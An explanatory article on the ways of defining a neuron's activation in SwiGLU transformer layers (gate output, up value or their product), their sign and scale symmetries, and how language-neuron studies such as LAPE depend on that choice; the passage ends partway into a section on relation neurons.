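# How to define a neuron's activation in SwiGLU feed-forward layers

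## What a SwiGLU neuron computes and what can be read from it

SwiGLU is a design for the feed-forward layers of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer keeps a long vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its text. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, and the model computes probabilities for the next token from the final vector. Attention layers, which carry information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of hidden units, or neurons.

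Interpretability researchers have searched for SwiGLU neurons associated with a particular language, fact or concept. Such a search needs a number for how active a neuron is on a given token. In older transformers there was little choice of number, because each neuron had one input vector and produced one number. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors. It computes a number from each, applies a nonlinear function to one of them and multiplies the result by the other, so at least four numbers could reasonably be called its activation. Published studies have used several of them.

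### One number per neuron in the ordinary layer

An ordinary feed-forward layer, leaving out bias terms, computes

f(xK)V

Here x is the layer's input (the residual stream after a normalisation step), K and V are matrices of learned weights, and f is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The classic choice for f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each neuron has one column of K and one row of V. It takes the dot product of the input with its column, applies f, and multiplies its row by the result. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled rows over all neurons.

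*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) interprets this formula as a memory. A neuron's column of K is its key, a pattern to compare with the input. Its row of V is its value, the vector it writes to the residual stream. The dot product measures how well the input matches the key, and applying the ReLU to it gives what the paper calls the memory coefficient. An older type of network, the neural memory, has almost the same formula but uses a softmax for f, so its coefficients must sum to one, while those of a feed-forward layer need not.

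They tested the reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer and hence 65,536 keys. They drew ten keys at random from each layer and computed each key's memory coefficient on every prefix of every training sentence. For each key, a graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 highest-scoring prefixes. The students found at least one pattern for all 160 keys, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 percent of these top prefixes fitted some pattern. For example, one key in layer 10 scored highest on prefixes stating that someone or something is part of a group, and one in layer 16 on prefixes about television shows.

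The values were harder to read. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the model's output embeddings to rank possible next tokens, then checked whether the top-ranked token followed the prefix that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5 percent of neurons, which is low but far above the roughly 0.0004 percent expected from random guessing.

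The study uses the memory coefficient in three ways. It takes the prefixes with the largest coefficients as a key's triggers. It counts a memory as active when the coefficient is above zero, and by that count a typical input activates 10 to 50 percent of a layer's neurons. It also treats the coefficient as the weight on the value vector in the layer's output. With ReLU, these uses are consistent. The coefficient is never negative, so a neuron adds either a positive multiple of its value vector or nothing. ReLU also leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the best-matching prefixes are the same whether one ranks them before or after the nonlinearity.

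### Gating

*Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin et al., 2016) introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) for a language model that computes each position from a fixed window of preceding words. The unit makes two linear projections of its input, passes one through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, and multiplies the other by the result. The second branch stays linear to help training. An earlier unit applied a tanh to that branch, and the slope of the tanh scales down the training gradient at every layer, while a linear branch avoids that loss. The word "gate" is literal in this original form, because the sigmoid can let through anything from none to all of the linear signal but cannot amplify it or reverse its sign.

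Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put such units into the feed-forward layers of a transformer and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. One of them was Swish, which most people now call SiLU:

SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

The combination is SwiGLU. Each neuron now has a gate vector and an up vector on the input side and a down vector on the output side. It computes the following, where x is again the layer's input.

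| Quantity | Formula | Name |
|---|---|---|
| z | gate vector · x | gate pre-activation |
| s | SiLU(z) | gate output |
| u | up vector · x | up value |
| a | s · u | product |
| write | a · (down vector) | what the neuron adds to the residual stream |

Notation and terminology vary between papers. Dauphin and colleagues write V for the gate weights and W for the linear ones, while Shazeer uses the same letters the other way round. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) calls the up vector the linear input vector. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) calls the up-projection the value branch, although in the memory reading the value is the down vector. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for browsing the texts on which gated neurons are active, records all four scalars for every neuron. Its labels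 mostly follow the widely used library TransformerLens: "hook_pre" for z, "hook_pre_linear" for u and "hook_post" for a, with plain "swish" for s.

Shazeer compared the variants in a 12-layer encoder-decoder model, small by present standards, that learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Gated layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut their neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 per layer to keep the number of parameters equal. After full training, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.683 with an ungated Swish and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A bilinear variant, which multiplies the two projections without applying a nonlinearity to either, reached 1.648, a gain over ReLU about 70 percent as large as SwiGLU's. Each neuron's two input vectors play the same role in this variant, so neither is a gate. The multiplication seems to matter more than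 the nonlinearity on the gate branch. The 70 percent figure is uncertain because each variant had only one full-length run, and log-perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.010 across shorter repeat runs. Shazeer had no explanation for the gains.

Many model families still adopted SwiGLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among them, and Gerstner and Schütze add OLMo, Mistral and Yi. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, which differs from SwiGLU only in using GELU as the smooth curve on the gate branch.

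The product a takes over one role of the memory coefficient, that of write coefficient, because only a multiplies the down vector. The match score is less clear, because the neuron now takes the input's dot product with two vectors, and researchers disagree about which one is the key. Some researchers score neurons by gradients instead of using the raw numbers. Integrated gradients, for instance, adds up the gradient of the model's output as an activation rises from zero to its actual value. These methods still require choosing which number to treat as the activation.

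### One neuron on four tokens

A made-up example shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose a single neuron has the values of z and u below on four tokens.

| Token | z | s = SiLU(z) | u | a = s · u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.93 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 6 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.86 | −4 | −11.4 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.27 | 8 | −2.15 |

A researcher who wants to know what this neuron responds to will usually collect the texts on which it is most active. The top token is token 1 by gate output, token 4 by up value, token 2 by signed product, and token 3 by absolute product. Each measure would therefore lead the researcher to a different description of the same neuron.

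The rankings differ in more than their top token. Token 1 has the highest gate output but the smallest absolute product, because its up value is close to zero, so the neuron writes almost nothing there. On token 3 the neuron writes more than on the other three together, and it writes a negative multiple of its down vector. Over the four tokens, the mean gate output is 1.71 and the mean up value is 2.53, but the mean product is −2.83. If these tokens were a sample of French text, a study that averaged the gate output would report that the neuron is active on French, while one that averaged the signed product would report a strong negative activation.

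Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between each neuron's gate and up vectors in twelve models and found that most pairs are close to perpendicular. If the two vectors usually pointed the same way, z and u would rise and fall together, such mismatches would be rare, and the choice of definition would matter much less. With perpendicular vectors, the weights alone do not make z and u rise and fall together, but the two can still be correlated on real text, so the measurement does not show that they are unrelated in practice.

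It helps to write the product out in full. Since SiLU(z) is z times sigmoid(z),

a = sigmoid(z) · z · u

A SwiGLU neuron's activation is the bilinear product of Shazeer's variant, z times u, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the gate. The factor is close to 1 for large positive z and about one half for z near zero, which is why SiLU roughly halves very small inputs, as *nGPT* (2024) observes. If z and u are both large and positive, or both close to zero, exchanging the gate and up vectors therefore barely changes the activation. The exchange matters almost only when one of the dot products is negative. For token 3, it makes z −4 and u 3, and the activation changes from −11.4 to −0.22.

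### The sign of the gate

SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a sigmoid, which is always positive, so SiLU(z) has the same sign as z. Counting how often the gate is positive therefore gives the same result before and after the nonlinearity. The product of SiLU(z) and u is positive only when z and u have the same sign. In the example, the gate is positive on tokens 1, 2 and 3, but the product is positive only on tokens 1 and 2.

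For negative z, SiLU stays only slightly below zero. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing et al., 2017) gives its lowest value as about −0.28, at z of about −1.28. The two numbers differ by exactly one because the slope of SiLU, sigmoid(z) times [1 + z(1 − sigmoid(z))], is zero where z(1 − sigmoid(z)) = −1. Multiplying out gives z − SiLU(z) = −1, so SiLU(z) = z + 1 at the lowest point. As z decreases further, SiLU rises back towards zero.

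As a result, z and s rank tokens in the same order when z is positive, but not always when z is negative. For example, SiLU(−1) is −0.27 and SiLU(−4) is −0.07, so a token with z = −4 ranks above one with z = −1 by gate output. This does not affect rankings of the strongest examples, but it may affect percentiles or correlations computed over all tokens.

One can often treat a negative gate as closed, but the neuron's write isn't always negligible, because the up value u has no upper limit. When z is negative, the size of the product is at most 0.28 times the size of u. Token 4, with a negative gate and u = 8, has a larger write than tokens 1 and 2, whose gates are open. Matching token 3 through a negative gate would require an up value of about 41. A negative gate weakens the write greatly, and more so the further z is from −1.28. At z = −10, the gate output is −0.0005 and the neuron is effectively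 off.

There is evidence that models use this region. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* examines a small group of neurons whose output distributions are far from the usual bell curve and which respond differently to similar inputs. The experiment sets only the negative pre-activations of these neurons to zero. The results suggest that the negative region contributes to the model's computation and is more than a by-product of easier training. The study covers smooth activation functions in general and tests only a selected group of neurons, so it does not estimate how often small negative gate outputs matter in a typical SwiGLU layer.

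Geva and colleagues' count of active memories has no direct counterpart in SwiGLU layers either. ReLU produces exact zeros, and a neuron with coefficient zero is inactive. SiLU is zero only at z = 0, so practically every SwiGLU neuron has a nonzero product on every token. To separate active neurons from inactive ones, a researcher has to choose a sign or a threshold as the criterion and decide which number to apply it to.

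### Switching a neuron off

Many studies test neurons by zero-ablation. They set a neuron's activation to zero during a forward pass and measure the effect, such as whether the model still produces fluent French or recalls a fact. The result is the same whether they set z, s, u or the product of s and u to zero. If z is zero, then s is SiLU(0), which is also zero, and the product is zero whenever s or u is. In every case the neuron contributes zero times its down vector and the layer's other neurons are unaffected, so all later layers receive exactly the same input.

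This makes some comparisons between studies easier. Two groups that define activation differently may see different damage when they ablate the neurons they have found. If both set whole neurons to zero on the same tokens, the difference must come from which neurons they picked, how many, or what text they tested the model on. The definition of activation may well have influenced their choice of neurons, but it has no further effect once the list is fixed.

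Zero is the only replacement value that gives the same result whether it is applied to the gate output s, the up value u or their product a. Some researchers prefer to replace an activation with its mean, because zero may be an unusual value for the neuron. On token 1 of the example, the product is 0.39. Replacing the gate output with its mean over the four tokens changes the product to 0.17, replacing the up value with its mean changes it to 9.9, and replacing the product with its own mean changes it to −2.83. "Mean ablation" can therefore refer to three different experiments. The choice among s, u and a doesn't matter when amplifying a neuron, because doubling any of them doubles the write. Doubling the gate pre-activation z does not, and on token 4 it makes the write smaller, because SiLU(−2) is closer to zero than SiLU(−1).

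The effect of a partial ablation also depends on which quantity the researcher ablates. Setting negative values to zero removes the write on token 4 if done to the gate, the write on token 3 if done to the up value, and both if done to the product. The experiment on negative pre-activations was a partial ablation of this kind, so its result cannot be carried over to negative values of the product.

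Zero-ablating a neuron is the same experiment whichever number a study calls the activation, and it has two problems. The first is that it removes a different amount of signal from different neurons, and even from the same neuron on different prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) also describes a neuron by a fixed vector that it writes and a number that scales it, and places every intervention on that number on a common axis. It uses pairs of prompts, one true and one false, that are otherwise alike. On the axis, +1 is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, −1 is its activation on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron no longer responds differently to the true and false prompts. If the two activations are 3 and −3, an activation of zero lies at the midpoint, so zero-ablation removes the distinction. If they are 3 and 1, an activation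 of zero lies at −2, beyond the partner's value. The second problem is that later parts of the network shift in response to the ablation, which can hide some of the damage.

### Sign and scale

A neuron's up and down vectors can be rescaled in a way that its gate vector can't. If we multiply the up vector by some number c and divide the down vector by c, the up value and the product are both multiplied by c. The write is the product times the down vector, so the two factors cancel. Kim notes that for any positive c, this rescaling in SwiGLU leaves the gate unchanged and multiplies the activation by c, while the layer still computes the same function of its input.

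The argument also works for c = −1. Gerstner and Schütze list as a basic property of gated neurons that reversing the signs of the linear input and output vectors together does not change the neuron's behaviour. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the general form for a whole layer without biases. Reordering the neurons leaves the layer's output unchanged, and so does multiplying each neuron's up vector by any nonzero number and dividing its down vector by the same number.

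Applying the sign reversal to the example changes the sign of all four up values, and therefore of all four products, but leaves the model's predictions the same. The top token is still token 1 by gate output and token 3 by absolute product. It changes from token 4 to token 3 by up value, and from token 2 to token 3 by signed product. The up value was positive on three of the four tokens and is now positive on one.

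A trained model is about equally likely to contain either version. Training normally starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, so the two versions are equally probable at the start. Reversing the signs of the up and down vectors also reverses their gradients, so the versions stay equivalent throughout ordinary training. A search that accepts only neurons with a high positive product on French text would accept one version and could reject the other.

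A positive c is less disruptive because it preserves the order of tokens within one neuron, so lists of top examples stay the same. But it affects comparisons between neurons and any fixed threshold on u or a. Suppose neuron A has a product of 2 and a down vector of length 1, while neuron B has a product of 1 and a down vector of length 3. A is more active as measured by the product, but B writes a vector 1.5 times as long. The length of the write is the absolute product times the length of the down vector, and it doesn't depend on c.

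Raw gradients also depend on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a neuron's up weights by c and dividing its down weights by c shrinks the gradient with respect to the up weights by a factor of c. Kim proves that rescalings of this kind can put a network's components in any order of gradient size without changing its predictions. A score that multiplies the activation by its gradient stays the same because the factors of c cancel.

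Paired projections can differ in size even in models that nobody has deliberately rescaled. In the eight public checkpoints that Kim examined, the differences were small, and factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance them. Those factors describe whole blocks of weights, and single neurons could be more unbalanced. Compression can add to the imbalance. Kim points to quantisation methods, which store weights at lower precision and first even out their ranges across neighbouring layers or move scale from the activations into the weights. Two copies of one model can then produce identical outputs with activations of different sizes.

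None of this applies to the gate vector. Doubling it does not double the gate output, since SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76, so dividing another vector by two would not undo the change. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary ReLU layer, where one can multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number without changing the result. The scale of Geva and colleagues' memory coefficient was therefore already a convention, but its sign was not, because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently and a neuron with its key reversed would respond to other texts. In a SwiGLU layer, one can instead rescale the up and down vectors against each other, and can also flip the signs of both.

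Reversing the gate vector also changes the layer. For any z, SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, because sigmoid(z) and sigmoid(−z) add up to one. The reversal would therefore change the neuron's write by z times u times the down vector, and flipping the sign of the up vector would not undo this change. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, find the same division between the gate vector and the other two when they examine how much a layer's inputs and outputs reveal about its weights. In the layers they tested, they could determine each neuron's gate vector, including its length and direction. They could determine the up and down vectors only as a pair, with one number per neuron left free.

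A positive gate is therefore a fact about what the layer computes, unlike a positive up value or product by itself. The product's sign is meaningful when read together with the down vector. Suppose the example neuron's down vector raises the probability of the word "again". On token 3 the product is −11.4, so the neuron lowers that probability. In the sign-reversed twin, the product is +11.4 and the down vector points the other way, so the probability falls by the same amount.

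## Language neurons identified by the sign of the gate

A common way to find language neurons in SwiGLU models uses only the gate. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) set the convention in *Language-Specific Neurons*, where they count a neuron as active on a token if its gate output is above zero. They wanted to know whether multilingual models have neurons that serve mainly one language, and how well a model handles that language without them.

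The rule comes from ordinary feed-forward layers, where Tang and colleagues define a neuron as one column of the first weight matrix followed by the nonlinearity. They cite the original work on ReLU for the threshold of zero. For gated layers, they apply the same definition to the gate and leave out the up-projection, although it appears in their formula for the layer. They count one neuron per hidden unit, which gives LLaMA-2 70B about 2.29 million. This definition let them use the same method on models without gates, such as BLOOM and OPT, and on gated models, such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

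### From gate signs to a language score

Tang and colleagues ran LLaMA-2 on Wikipedia text in English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, with 100 million tokens per language. For each neuron and each language k, they computed an activation probability:

p(k) = share of tokens in language k on which the gate output is above zero

They then divided the neuron's probabilities by their sum, so that the resulting shares p′(k) add up to one across languages, and took the entropy of these shares:

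LAPE = −Σ p′(k) · log p′(k)

The name stands for language activation probability entropy. This entropy is zero for a neuron whose gate opens in only one language and highest for one whose gate opens equally often in all languages.

In an invented example, a neuron's gate is open on 60 percent of French tokens, 12 percent of Spanish tokens and 8 percent of Chinese tokens. Dividing these probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives shares of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.216 + 0.285 + 0.230, or about 0.73. The maximum for three languages is log 3, about 1.10.

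Dividing by the sum discards the overall level of the activation probabilities. A neuron with probabilities of 6, 1.2 and 0.8 percent also scores 0.73, although its gate is closed on nearly all French text. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest LAPE and assign a neuron to a language only if its activation probability for that language exceeds the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. For LLaMA-2 70B that threshold is 0.515. Only the first of the two invented neurons would pass this threshold for French.

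This filter only passes neurons whose gate is open on more than half of all tokens in at least one language, including punctuation, names and numbers. It would reject a neuron that responds only to French verb endings, even though that neuron is specific to French. The method also misses neurons whose gates open unusually rarely in one language. If a neuron's gate opens on 10 percent of French tokens and 60 percent of tokens in each of the other six languages, the neuron's LAPE is 1.87, close to the maximum of 1.95, so it doesn't look language-specific.

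### What Tang and colleagues found

In LLaMA-2 70B, the method selected a fixed 1 percent of the 2.29 million neurons, or about 23,000, so this total doesn't estimate how many language neurons the model has. The split between languages is more informative. Only 836 neurons belonged to English, compared with 4,980 for Vietnamese, 6,154 for Spanish and similar numbers for the other four languages. The counts add up to about 34,500 because some neurons belong to several languages, with an average of about 1.5 languages per selected neuron.

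Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer neurons because it dominates the training data. But LAPE measures how exclusive a neuron is to particular languages, not how much of the model processes each language. They also suggest that the first layers convert other languages into a shared representation centred on English. If so, many neurons that process English would also be active on French and Chinese text, and LAPE would not count them as English neurons.

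Most of the selected neurons were near the two ends of the network. The second of the model's 80 layers had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues interpret the early neurons as converting the input into the shared representation and the late ones as converting the result back into words of a particular language. As evidence, they found that translations of the same text had the most similar internal representations in the middle layers, which had few language neurons.

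To test whether the neurons matter, they set the activations of each language's neurons to zero and had the model answer open-ended questions in six languages. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Some of the ratings are below.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
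| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Removing a language's own neurons hurt the model's performance in that language the most. Without its Chinese neurons, the model answered a question in Simplified Chinese with a mixture of traditional characters and English. Removing random neurons had almost no effect, but this is a weak control. The selected neurons cluster in a few layers and their gates are positive unusually often, while random neurons are spread over the whole network. The neurons of other languages are a better comparison because Tang and colleagues chose them by the same procedure.

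By that comparison, the effect is real but less specific. Zeroing the Spanish neurons hurt French answers almost as much as zeroing the French ones, as one might expect for related languages. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish rating by 1 point, compared with 1.5 points for zeroing the Spanish neurons. Tang and colleagues report negligible effects on other languages in the smaller 7B model when they measure perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. The ratings of the 70B model's answers show larger effects on other languages.

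These neurons can also be used to steer the model's output language. LLaMA-2 often answers in a different language from the question. Raising the target language's neurons to their average activation in that language increased the share of answers in the right language from 40 to 99 percent for Indonesian and from 79 to 100 percent for Japanese. Quality ratings rose for five of the six languages. Tang and colleagues define activation as the gate output, so the up value still determines the sign of what each neuron writes and much of its size. Fixing the product of the gate output and the up value at its average would make the neuron write the same vector on every token.

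### Counting signs or averaging values

Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with a variant called language activation value entropy (LAVE), which computes the entropy from a neuron's mean activation value in each language instead of its activation probability. On LLaMA-2 7B, zeroing the neurons LAVE selected for one language interfered with others. For example, zeroing its Indonesian neurons also raised the perplexity of Spanish text.

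LAPE and LAVE both use the gate output, so comparing them doesn't show which number to call the activation. They differ in how they summarise the gate output across tokens. LAVE takes the mean, so a gate output of 6 on one token in a hundred counts as much as 0.06 on every token, and a few unusual tokens can decide a neuron's score. LAPE counts each token with a positive gate output once, however large that output is.

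Negative values may also have contributed to LAVE's poor result. A mostly closed neuron has a mean gate output slightly below zero, but entropy requires shares that are zero or positive. A neuron with means of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1 has no meaningful shares unless one clips the negative values or drops their signs. Dropping the signs would count a closed gate as slightly active. Tang and colleagues mention only that they normalise the values, so the poor result could come from the averaging or from the handling of negative values.

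### What the count leaves out

LAPE does not use the up value. In the earlier example, it would count the neuron as active on token 1, where the neuron writes almost nothing, and as inactive on token 4, where it writes more than five times as much. Gerstner and Schütze point out more generally that positive activations are not enough to understand a gated neuron, because the gate and the up value can each be positive or negative.

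Errors on single tokens might average out over 100 million of them. A more serious problem arises if the up value depends on the language. Suppose a neuron's gate is open on 60 percent of tokens in every language, but its up value is large on French text and close to zero elsewhere. Removing the neuron would affect mainly French, yet its LAPE is at the maximum, so the search discards it. A neuron whose gate opens only on French text gets the best possible score, even if its up value is always near zero and it has almost no effect. Tang and colleagues did not measure how common either case is.

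Researchers who want to save computation define a neuron's activity by its output. *ReLU2 Wins* (2024) counts a neuron as active if the magnitude of its output exceeds a threshold, so that inactive neurons can be skipped. This suits the purpose because skipping a neuron removes exactly its output. The definition would also avoid both errors in the example, but it requires choosing a threshold, while the gate has a natural one at zero.

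The gate's sign also has an advantage over the product's sign, which flips when one reverses a neuron's up and down vectors together, a change that leaves the model's output the same. Suppose a neuron's product is positive on 90 percent of French tokens and on half of Spanish and Chinese tokens. An entropy score based on these frequencies would be 1.06. After the reversal, the product is positive on only 10 percent of French tokens, and the score falls to 0.93. This score could therefore identify different language neurons in two equivalent copies of a model, while LAPE identifies the same ones in both because the reversal doesn't affect the gate.

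Tang and colleagues select neurons by the gate alone but test them with zero-ablation, which removes everything a neuron writes, including what it writes through a negative gate, which the count treated as inactivity. The fall in the Chinese ratings therefore shows that the model's Chinese depends on what the selected neurons write together, but not that each neuron contributes. Some could have small up values throughout and add nothing to the damage.

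The experiment also does not show that the gate is a better guide than the product. To show that, one would need to select two equally long lists of neurons from the same text, one using the gate and the other using the product, and ablate both in the same way. Neither LAVE nor any of Tang and colleagues' other comparison methods provides this test.

### Amplifying language neurons

Several later studies reuse LAPE, and others borrow its notation but measure something else. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie et al., 2025) increased the activations of language neurons in 18 languages. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) also aimed at steering and covered 21 languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu et al., 2025) applied the LAPE score to programming languages. *Interpreting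 Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi et al., 2026) looked for neurons associated with storytelling.

| Study | Gated models | Basis for selecting neurons | Number changed in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | LLaMA-2, Mistral | sign of gate output | gate output |
| Rahmanisa and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, SeaLLMs-v3 | sign of the activation function's output, which is the gate output | same |
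| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo, Aya Expanse | LAPE | gate output or product (the description fits both) |
| Kargaran and colleagues | CodeLlama, Llama 3.1 | sign of gate output | gate output |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | correlation of the product with ratings | product |

Much of the work on amplification responds to a negative result. Mondal and colleagues (2025) tested whether language neurons can help a model transfer its abilities from one language to another. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, Mondal's team replaced the neurons' activations or fine-tuned the neurons, and saw limited improvement on tests of logical inference and question answering, with some negative transfer. They also tried deactivating neurons by setting each one to a low percentile of its activations instead of zero.

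Rahmanisa and colleagues repeated both kinds of deactivation alongside their amplification experiments. They kept Tang and colleagues' thresholds but identified the neurons from far less text, about 30,000 words per language. In one experiment, they gave a model an incomplete factual sentence in one language and measured how often an intervention raised the probability of the answer in a second language relative to the answer in the first. Setting the second language's neurons to a typical or high value from text in that language had this effect more than 90 percent of the time on average.

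Deactivating neurons sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. For Indonesian sentences in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, setting the French neurons to zero made the French answer relatively more likely in 85 percent of cases. Setting them to the 10th percentile did so in only 8 percent. A possible explanation is that the gates of French neurons are mostly negative on Indonesian text. Setting the gate output to zero would then raise it slightly, while setting it to the 10th percentile, which is below zero, would lower it. This can't be the full explanation, because setting the Chinese or Russian neurons to zero had the expected effect. But it shows why zero isn't automatically a neutral value for a SiLU gate.

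Amplification mostly affected which language the model wrote in. When Rahmanisa and colleagues asked the 7B SeaLLMs model to translate from English without naming French as the target, it scored 0.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Amplifying the French neurons raised the score to 25. When the prompt named French, the model scored 30.5 without intervention, and amplification lowered the score by 1.4. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Amplifying another language's neurons usually reduced accuracy, by as much as 7 points.

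Gurgurov and colleagues had more success with transfer across languages, with modest gains or no change for most pairs. They attribute the difference from Mondal and colleagues' result to using a wider range of languages, adding to activations instead of replacing them, and testing without fine-tuning. All three changed at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. The choice of activation probably doesn't explain why Gurgurov and colleagues saw better transfer than Rahmanisa and colleagues, since both selected their neurons by LAPE.

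Their method adds a neuron's average activation in the target language to its current value, and sets the activations of the unwanted language's neurons to zero or a small negative number. They tested it on six simple questions that the model had to answer in a different language from the question. With the top 5 percent of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the method succeeded 55 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when they replaced activations instead of adding to them. Adding a single direction computed from average activations succeeded 51 percent of the time.

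The paper applies the addition to the "post-activation tensor after the gated projection layer", which could mean the gate output or the product. The two interventions can have opposite effects. Suppose a neuron's average on French text is 2 for the gate output and 1.5 for the product, and that on the current token its gate output is 0.1 and its up value is −3. The product is then −0.3. Adding 2 to the gate output changes the product to −6.3, while adding 1.5 to the product changes it to 1.2. Adding a fixed value to the product always shifts the neuron's contribution to the layer's output by the same vector, whereas adding one to the gate output causes a shift proportional to the up value, which reverses direction when the up value changes sign. Anyone reproducing the result would have to determine which of the two the code does.

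### Where the language neurons are

Gurgurov and colleagues found most language neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in layers 17 to 28 of 32 and few in the early layers, whereas Tang and colleagues found them at both ends of LLaMA-2. The definition of activity probably does not explain the difference, because both studies used LAPE. Tang and colleagues also found language neurons concentrated in the late layers of BLOOM, which has no gates, so this pattern does not require gating. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data explain the discrepancy.

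The choice of texts also matters. Kargaran and colleagues applied the same score to the same Llama 3.1 8B model, but compared eleven programming languages and English. They give the formula for gated layers and state that a neuron is active if its gate output exceeds zero. The 95th-percentile filter was 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B, close to the value for LLaMA-2 70B. They chose the same number of neurons for each language, about 400 by default, because the original procedure gives some languages many more than others.

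Most of their neurons were in the first five layers, with a smaller group around layers 18 to 22. But neurons exclusive to a single programming language tended to be in the last three layers. With the same model and definition, changing the texts therefore shifted the location of "language neurons" from late to early layers. LAPE scores a neuron relative to the languages being compared, so a neuron that is specific to Python among programming languages may not stand out among human languages.

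LAPE finds neurons that a language does not share with others, and closely related languages may share nearly all of theirs. Of the 21 human languages that Gurgurov and colleagues compared, English had the fewest neurons at the 1 percent level, with 61, while Chinese had 681 and Tibetan 1,492. When Kargaran and colleagues compared English with programming languages, they easily found English neurons whose removal hurt English and left code mostly intact. Removing the neurons selected for C# or Java also affected other programming languages, probably because the model represents them all in similar ways. In CodeLlama, English was the only language with clearly separate neurons, but the model can still have neurons that process Java along with other languages.

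### Narrative neurons and the same formula

Liu and colleagues' definition of a neuron's activation is easy to mistake for Tang and colleagues'. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues use nearly the same formula, which defines the activation as the output of the nonlinearity. This is accurate for GPT-2, the only one of their three models with ordinary layers. For the two gated models, they specify that they use the input to the down-projection, which is the product.

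They also selected neurons by correlation instead of sign count. For each neuron, they computed the rank correlation between its average activation over a passage's tokens and a rating of how story-like the passage was, based on its characters, sequence of events and setting. They selected neurons with a correlation of at least 0.5, 4,157 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,470 in Gemma 2 2B. Zeroing these neurons raised prediction loss more on story-like passages than on others. The correlation between the increase in loss and the rating was 0.65 in both models, and close to zero for random neurons.

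The product includes the up value, so this search could find a neuron that LAPE would miss because its gate is open on every kind of text. But the product's sign is arbitrary. A neuron with a correlation of −0.6 could be rewritten as an equivalent neuron with a correlation of +0.6, and only the second version would make the list. The search may have missed roughly as many narrative neurons in the gated models as it found. Selecting by the absolute value of the correlation would include both versions.

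## Relation neurons with gate, up and down outputs counted separately

Some researchers treat every output of every weight matrix as a neuron and score each one separately. The gate pre-activation z and the up value u of one hidden unit therefore count as two neurons, and either can appear in the final list without the other, while the hidden unit itself gets no score.

Counting the gate, up and down outputs separately makes the number of neurons hard to compare with other studies, but it lets researchers restrict the search to one projection while keeping the model, text, scoring rule and ablation the same. One study of neurons for types of facts did this in an appendix, and the gate outputs gave very different results from the up outputs.

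### Expert units in GPT-2

The convention comes from a study of GPT-2, which has no gates. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (cited in later papers as Cuadros et al.), looked for "expert units" that detect a concept such as "bird". They collected sentences with and without the concept, recorded each unit's highest output over the tokens of each sentence, and measured how well this maximum predicts whether the concept is present.

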